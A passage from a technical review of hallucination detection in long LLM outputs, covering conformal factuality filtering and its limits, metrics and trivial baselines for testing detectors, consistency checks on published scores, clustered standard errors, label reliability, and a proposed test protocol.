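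The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When the researchers repeatedly split their data at random, the share of error-free outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer with one small calibration set could therefore set a target of 80% and get 70%. Larger sets reduce this variation, and high targets require them. With 30 calibration passages, the method removes every claim if the target is above 30/31, or 96.8%. A 99% target requires at least 99 passages.

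### Where the guarantee falls short

A 90% guarantee that filtered answers are correct, averaged over all prompts, could mean 98% for famous people and 82% for obscure ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the training data. They therefore let the stated probability vary with the prompt. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% level removed almost all of GPT-3.5's answer, while a 63% level kept almost all of it. The method chose levels to keep at least 70% of the claims. On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well.

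Cherian and colleagues also improved the detector by learning to combine four confidence scores. At a fixed 90% level, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a fixed level but rescales the scores for each prompt before applying the threshold. A probability of 63% reflects the uncertainty of an answer to a hard question, but the reader still has to decide whether to rely on that answer.

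The guarantee can also fail if the calibration passages differ from the passages being filtered. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated filters on claims by GPT-4 and applied them to text from smaller open models. The share of outputs with no false claims could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty. A developer who changes the model, the splitter or the kind of prompt should therefore calibrate again.

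Empty outputs count as correct, since they contain no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this can inflate the results. In the September study, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered 60 questions from each of three datasets after up to three rounds of searching, each building on the last. A model judged whether the evidence supported each claim.

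Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. At a 95% target, the figure rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers still contained any text. The overall rate combines the two kinds of answer:

*P*(passes) = *P*(empty) + *P*(not empty) × *P*(fully supported, given not empty)

GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, are the clearest example of this problem. The overall rate was 96.4%, but empty answers contributed about 90 of those percentage points. Only 71.7% of the answers that still had text were fully supported. At the looser 80% target, 64.6% of answers still had text, and 70.3% of those were fully supported. The stricter filter therefore emptied most of the remaining answers but barely improved the reliability of the rest.

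The scoring method may be partly to blame. A claim scored well if a retrieved document resembled both the question and the claim. "Voss was born in 1931" and "Voss was born in 1928" would both resemble her biography, so similarity is a weak guide to which is true. The calibration sets were also small. With 30 answers and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so the highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set determines the threshold.

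Rehman and Yeh (2026) reported better results in October in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, where they let the model decide when to search again. They tested Llama and GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. At the 95% target, 89% to 96% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, but only 17% to 60% of all answers had any text left. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share of GPT-6 Luna's non-empty answers that were fully supported from 65% to 89%, but it emptied 83% of the model's answers. These are answers to questions, not biographies, but any report of conformal filtering should give the same figures: how many outputs are empty, how many claims remain, and how often the non-empty outputs are correct.

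### Keeping a claim only with its support

Filtering claims one at a time can remove a step that a later step needs. In an example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. Filtering each claim separately deletes the second calculation but keeps the step that uses it, so the reader can't follow the argument.

They therefore require coherent factuality, meaning that each claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted facts. Their filter uses a graph showing which claims depend on which others. At each possible threshold, it removes the claims that look too risky, then every claim that depends on them. It calibrates the threshold on these reduced graphs. The guarantee has the same form as before, with "coherently factual" in place of "true", and again assumes exchangeability.

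On competition mathematics, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When the researchers returned the filtered solutions to GPT and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% before filtering to 10% with coherent filtering at a 95% target, but only to 26% with the ordinary filter.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that separate filtering is enough for biographies, and that the dependencies coherent filtering needs may not be available in practice. Both points are fair for most biographical claims, but Voss's age is an exception. A detector may give "31" high confidence because it fits the false birth year. A coherent filter that removed the birth year would also remove the age and the record, whatever their scores. But if the detector wrongly doubted a correct birth year, the filter would remove a correct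 age too. Until models can produce reliable dependency graphs for biographies, it is safer to limit coherent filtering to calculations and other explicit inferences.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

The any-error rule is the natural choice for blocking answers, but it should apply only to errors that matter. If 98% of claims are correct and errors are independent, blocking on any error would stop nearly two thirds of 50-claim answers, even with a perfect detector. A medical service could block an answer that gives a wrong dose but show one that gives a wrong publication year with a warning. If the service removes individual claims instead of blocking whole answers, it also needs a plan for when no claims are left, such as passing the question to a person.

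Factual precision and F1@*K* work well together for ranking models that answer the same prompts. The share of error-free answers is worth adding only when the answers are of similar length, because otherwise a model can rank higher by writing less. Counting root errors helps explain a difference in precision, since two models may get the same number of facts wrong but draw different numbers of conclusions from those errors.

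A single score for the passage mainly helps an editor decide what to read first. If the detector's probabilities are reliable, the expected number of errors, Σ *q*ᵢ, is a good way to rank drafts. Within a draft, the editor needs to see every false claim, including the derived ones. The checker should group the claims about Voss's age and the record under the claim about her birth year, and list the reason for the prize separately.

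## Testing whether a detector works

Developers test a detector by comparing its output with human labels. The choice of metric matters a great deal because test sets of long text seldom contain equal numbers of accurate and faulty passages. On some commonly used sets, a program that ignores the text scores higher than the published detectors.

### The usual measures

Let TP be the number of faulty passages that a detector flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of accurate passages it flags and TN the number it does not flag.

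| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged passages that are faulty |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of faulty passages that the detector flags |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all passages | Share of verdicts that are correct |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Average of the accuracy on faulty and on accurate passages |
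| AUROC | No threshold needed | Chance that a random faulty passage gets a worse score than a random accurate one |

Precision, F1 and accuracy change with the base rate, even if the detector performs the same on each kind of passage, but recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC don't. A detector that gives every passage the same label has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Detectors that ignore the text

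In WikiBio-GPT3, 226 of the 238 passages contain an error, so flagging every passage gives an accuracy of 95.0% and an F1 of 97.4. GCA, the graph-based detector, had the best results in Fang and colleagues' table, with an accuracy of 83.2% and an F1 of 90.7.

A reader can also use accuracy and F1 together to calculate, to within rounding, how many passages of each kind a detector got right. The counts below were calculated this way from the published scores.

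| Detector on WikiBio-GPT3 | Faulty passages flagged (of 226) | Accurate passages flagged (of 12) | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 226 | 12 | 95.0% | 97.4 | 50% |
| GCA | about 195 | about 9 | 83.2% | 90.7 | about 56% |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 125 | 1 | 57.1% | 71.0 | 73% |
| Semantic entropy | 113 | 0 | 52.5% | 66.7 | 75% |

GCA's lead depends on the measure, since balanced accuracy exactly reverses the ranking. Semantic entropy missed half of the faulty passages but raised no false alarms, while GCA flagged most of the accurate passages as well as most of the faulty ones. The table can't establish which detector is best, because it covers only 12 accurate passages and misclassifying one of them lowers balanced accuracy by about four points.

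PHD has the opposite imbalance, with 78 faulty articles out of 300. A detector that never flags anything is right 74% of the time. This is higher than GCA's 68.3% and every other article-level accuracy on PHD in the main tables of Fang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues.

| Detector on PHD | Faulty articles flagged (of 78) | Accurate articles flagged (of 222) | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
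|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 74.0% | 0 | 50% |
| Always flag | 78 | 222 | 26.0% | 41.3 | 50% |
| Flag the 100 least-known subjects | 40 | 60 | 67.3% | 44.9 | 62% |
| GCA | 59 | 76 | 68.3% | 55.4 | 71% |
| Reverse validation, list of requirements | 60 | 65 | 72.3% | 59.1 | 74% |

The baseline in the third row uses only the number of Google results for the subject, recorded when PHD's subjects were chosen. It beats four of the six rival methods in Fang and colleagues' table on both accuracy and F1. GCA and reverse validation beat it, so they must get some useful information from the article or from the model's answers, but they improve on it by much less than they improve on guessing.

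Length is another useful baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. Length could predict hallucination even better for whole passages, because a longer passage makes more claims and one false claim makes the passage faulty.

### A test set with only errors

TripleCom, the set that Fang and colleagues built to test for false connections between facts, contains only passages with such errors. A detector can't raise a false alarm on a set like this, so its precision is always 100%. Accuracy and recall are then the same number, *a*, and

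F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a*)

The published results for GCA and five of its six rivals fit this formula. GCA's accuracy of 86.3% gives an F1 of 92.6 or 92.7, depending on rounding, and its published F1 is 92.7. The exception is Focus, whose accuracy of 60.1% would give 75.1 instead of the published 75.7. An accuracy of 60.9% would fit, so one digit may be wrong.

TripleCom therefore measures only recall, and that recall isn't specific to link errors. Because the verdict covers the whole passage, a detector gets full credit for flagging a passage over a wrong date even if it misses the link error.

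### Checking whether published scores are possible

Scores calculated from the same verdicts constrain one another, so a reader can sometimes find a mistake without rerunning the experiment. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) gives a general method for doing this. Given the numbers of positive and negative items, the method searches for whole-number counts that would produce all the reported scores after rounding. If none exist, either the scores or the assumed description of the experiment must be wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove the scores are right.

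The simplest check uses accuracy alone. Fang and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.2% for reverse validation on the 238 passages of WikiBio-GPT3, but that figure doesn't match any whole number of correct verdicts, since 188 would give 79.0% and 189 would give 79.4%.

The PHD results for HRKG-HD, Li and colleagues' detector, need one more step. With an accuracy of 71.3%, the detector was wrong on 28.7% of the articles. If *t* is the share of all articles that are true positives, then

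0.695 = 2*t* / (2*t* + 0.287), so *t* = 0.327

HRKG-HD would have to correctly flag about 98 of the 300 articles, but only 78 are faulty.

One possible explanation is that the F1 is an average over both classes. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for faulty articles and the F1 for accurate ones, fits the PHD scores if HRKG-HD caught 70 faulty articles and wrongly flagged 78 accurate ones. An average weighted by class size also fits, but only if HRKG-HD caught 23 and wrongly flagged 31. The type of average matters because these counts would describe very different detectors.

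HRKG-HD's published scores on WikiBio-GPT3 are an accuracy of 80.7% and an F1 of 78.9, but neither macro nor weighted averaging can produce that F1 at that accuracy. Macro F1 could be at most 61.5, and weighted F1 would be at least 84. The paper's appendix describes the set as all 238 passages and mentions no subset or special averaging. LHD has a similar problem. If 91% of its articles are faulty, an accuracy of 68.0% requires an F1 of at least 78.7 for detecting faulty articles, but the published F1 is 66.1.

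For all eight methods on all six sets in the table, the passage F1 is between 1.2 and 2.5 points below the accuracy. Such a steady gap is surprising when the base rate is 26% on one set and 95% on another. The gap varies as expected in Fang and colleagues' results, where GCA's F1 is well below its accuracy on PHD and well above it on WikiBio-GPT3.

Li and colleagues must therefore have used data or a calculation that differs from their published description, although readers can't tell how from the scores. The ranking of methods may still hold if they used the same calculation for each. But until the verdicts for individual articles are available, HRKG-HD's scores are weak evidence of how many errors it would catch.

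*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes an open-source package that developers can use to run these checks. In its example, a set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, and the scores include an accuracy of 0.8464. Changing the accuracy to 0.8474 makes the scores impossible to obtain together. Publishing the four counts would make these checks unnecessary.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

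Many detectors give a graded score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a passage counts as faulty. Yang and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore on PHD, using a threshold they had chosen on WikiBio-GPT3 passages, all of which were faulty. The detector flagged 76 of PHD's 78 faulty articles, but also about 216 of its 222 accurate ones, for an F1 of 41.1.

Fang and colleagues later chose a threshold for the same variant using PHD itself. Their scores imply that it flagged 46 faulty articles and 103 accurate ones. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 55%, but F1 was almost unchanged at 40.5. The borrowed threshold explains why SelfCheckGPT flagged nearly everything in the first test, but it doesn't explain the low F1, because this variant separated faulty from accurate articles poorly even with a threshold chosen for them.

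Choosing the threshold on the test set is also a problem, because the score then shows how well the detector could do when the answers are already known. The threshold can matter a lot. On the full WikiBio-GPT3 set, GCA correctly passed only two to four of the 12 accurate passages. When Fang and colleagues tested it with a separate threshold on those 12 passages and 48 faulty ones, it correctly passed 8 of the 12.

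The range of thresholds tested can also favour one method. For each graded-score method they compared with GCA, Fang and colleagues tried thresholds from the mean score up to three standard deviations above it. A higher score meant that hallucination was more likely, so these methods could usually flag only about half of the passages or fewer. A higher GCA score instead means that the text is more likely to be factual, so if the search for GCA's threshold covered the same range, as the appendix suggests, GCA could flag anything from about half of the passages to all of them. This is a large advantage on a set where 95% of passages are faulty. The reconstructed counts fit this explanation, with semantic entropy flagging 47% of the passages, SelfCheckGPT 53% and GCA about 86%.

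For a fair test, evaluators should choose each method's threshold on separate passages that resemble the test passages in length, subject and base rate, and should search the full range of thresholds for every method. They should also report AUROC, which shows whether a poor result comes from the scores or only from the threshold.

### Claims from one passage are not independent

A test of 5,490 claims sounds large, but if they come from 183 biographies of 30 claims each, it is much smaller than it looks. Claims about an obscure person tend to be wrong together, so the thirtieth claim in a biography adds less information than the first claim in a new one. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a formula by Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

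design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of claims per passage and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two claims from the same passage. With *n* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 5,490 claims carry about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. For a measured precision of 90%, the 95% margin of error almost doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

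*ρ* can be large even though the autocorrelation in GPT-4o's biographies is low. Autocorrelation compares claims with the average for their own biography, so it leaves out the differences between biographies that *ρ* also reflects.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that estimates the effect directly from the data. If *s*ᵢ is the result for claim *i*, *s̄* is the average result, *N* is the total number of claims and SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, the corrected standard error is given by

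SE² = SE₀² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different claims from the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A difference between two models that was three standard errors before the correction would be about one after it.

This formula is for averages, such as accuracy. For F1 or AUROC, it is easier to resample whole passages:

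1. Draw passages at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many passages as the original.
2. Include every claim from each passage drawn.
3. Calculate the scores of both detectors on this sample and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Testing both detectors on the same passages removes much of the noise, because a hard passage is usually hard for both. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free library that resamples whole groups. The library also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when a paper tests one new method against seven others.

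Resampling can't make up for having too few passages. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups for small sets. The test of semantic entropy on biographies used 150 claims about only 21 people, so its result needs confirmation on more people.

Judging whole passages avoids the problem of grouped claims, but the sample is often small. On PHD, GCA was three percentage points more accurate than reverse validation with a single question, a difference of 9 articles. McNemar's test uses only the articles where one method is right and the other wrong. By that test, a lead of 9 is significant at the 5% level only if there are at most 17 such articles. Each method made about 100 mistakes, so there were probably many more than 17, and the lead is probably not significant.

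### How reliable the factuality metrics are

All of these calculations assume that the labels are right. Amatya and colleagues examined this assumption in October 2026 while reproducing five methods for training models to be more factual. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then applied all five methods to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the answers with VeriScore. The only significant improvements over the original model were one small gain and one artefact of one-word answers.

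Changes to the scoring often mattered more than the training:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search | The original model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0% |
| Lower *K* in F1@*K* from 29 to 5 | The score for the same biographies rose from 0.331 to 0.442 |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them 0 | One method's precision rose from 10.1% to 78.1% |
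| Use a newly generated version of LongFact | Scores for the same model shifted by about 19 points |
| Grade short answers with a different model | Up to a third of the labels changed on one set |

The small gain of 0.017 in F1@*K* on biographies after removing irrelevant claims was no longer significant when *K* rose from 20 to 23. *K* rose only because the researchers added another run to the pool of answers they used to calculate it.

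The study also shows the value of comparing models side by side. When the researchers scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points, and the uncertainty range for this difference included the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for FactAlign, one of the five methods. They then scored FactAlign's released model and its base model together on 190 prompts. The gain was again 2.7 points, but the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 4.2, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

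To check VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both had judged. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates applied to the original model's biographies, the true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%:

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 = 0.57

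This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of each label and the calculation leaves out claims on which the two people disagreed.

Such mistakes also affect tests of detectors, because many use automatic labels. If 35% of the claims labelled false are supported, a perfect detector will appear to miss 35% of the errors. A detector that shares the labeller's mistakes can score higher than the perfect one. Developers who use automatic labels should therefore have people check a random sample of claims with each label, looking especially closely at those labelled false.

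### A test protocol

1. Run the trivial baselines on the same passages. These should include always flagging, never flagging, flagging the longest passages and flagging the least-known subjects. A new detector should also be compared with a simple method of similar cost, such as checking each claim against five new versions.

2. Report results at a balanced base rate and at the natural one. If a detector has recall *R* and wrongly flags a share *F* of accurate items, its precision at base rate *b* is *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*). With *R* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, precision is 89% when half of the claims are false, but only 7% when 1% are false, as in GPT-5's answers to LongFact. A balanced set is efficient for comparing detectors, while the second figure shows how many false alarms a user would see.

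3. Test link errors with matched correct passages. The best pairs come from people with two achievements and two prizes. One version gives the right reason for each prize and the other swaps the reasons. Both versions then have the same names, dates and length, so a detector can tell them apart only by checking the links. The pair should count as correct only if the detector flags the false version and passes the true one. Always flagging then scores 0, whereas on TripleCom it would score 100. Because these errors are planted, the test also needs some that models made unprompted.

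4. Report results by type of dependence. People who haven't seen the detector's output should label each error as a wrong reference, a link error, a derived error or an independent error. For derived errors, they should also mark the claim that the error came from. About 100 errors of each type are enough to measure recall to within 10 percentage points, if they come from different passages. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a useful model for such a breakdown. It reports detection rates separately for claims that contradict a source and claims that the source doesn't mention, and finds no significant difference for most detectors.

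5. Use text from current models. Errors are rare in this text, but people don't need to label all of it. Suppose that a detector flags 1,000 of 20,000 claims. The labellers can check all of the flagged claims and a random 2,000 of the other 19,000, then count each error in the random sample 9.5 times. This takes 3,000 labels instead of 20,000. The estimate of recall will be rough if the random sample contains only a few errors, so some harder prompts are useful as well.

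6. Report the cost per passage, including model calls, tokens, searches and time. GCA makes about 22 calls to GPT-4 just to extract and correct the triples from a passage and its ten new versions, before it asks any questions. Reverse validation needs two calls in total. The fairest comparison gives each method the same budget and shows how its results change as the budget grows.
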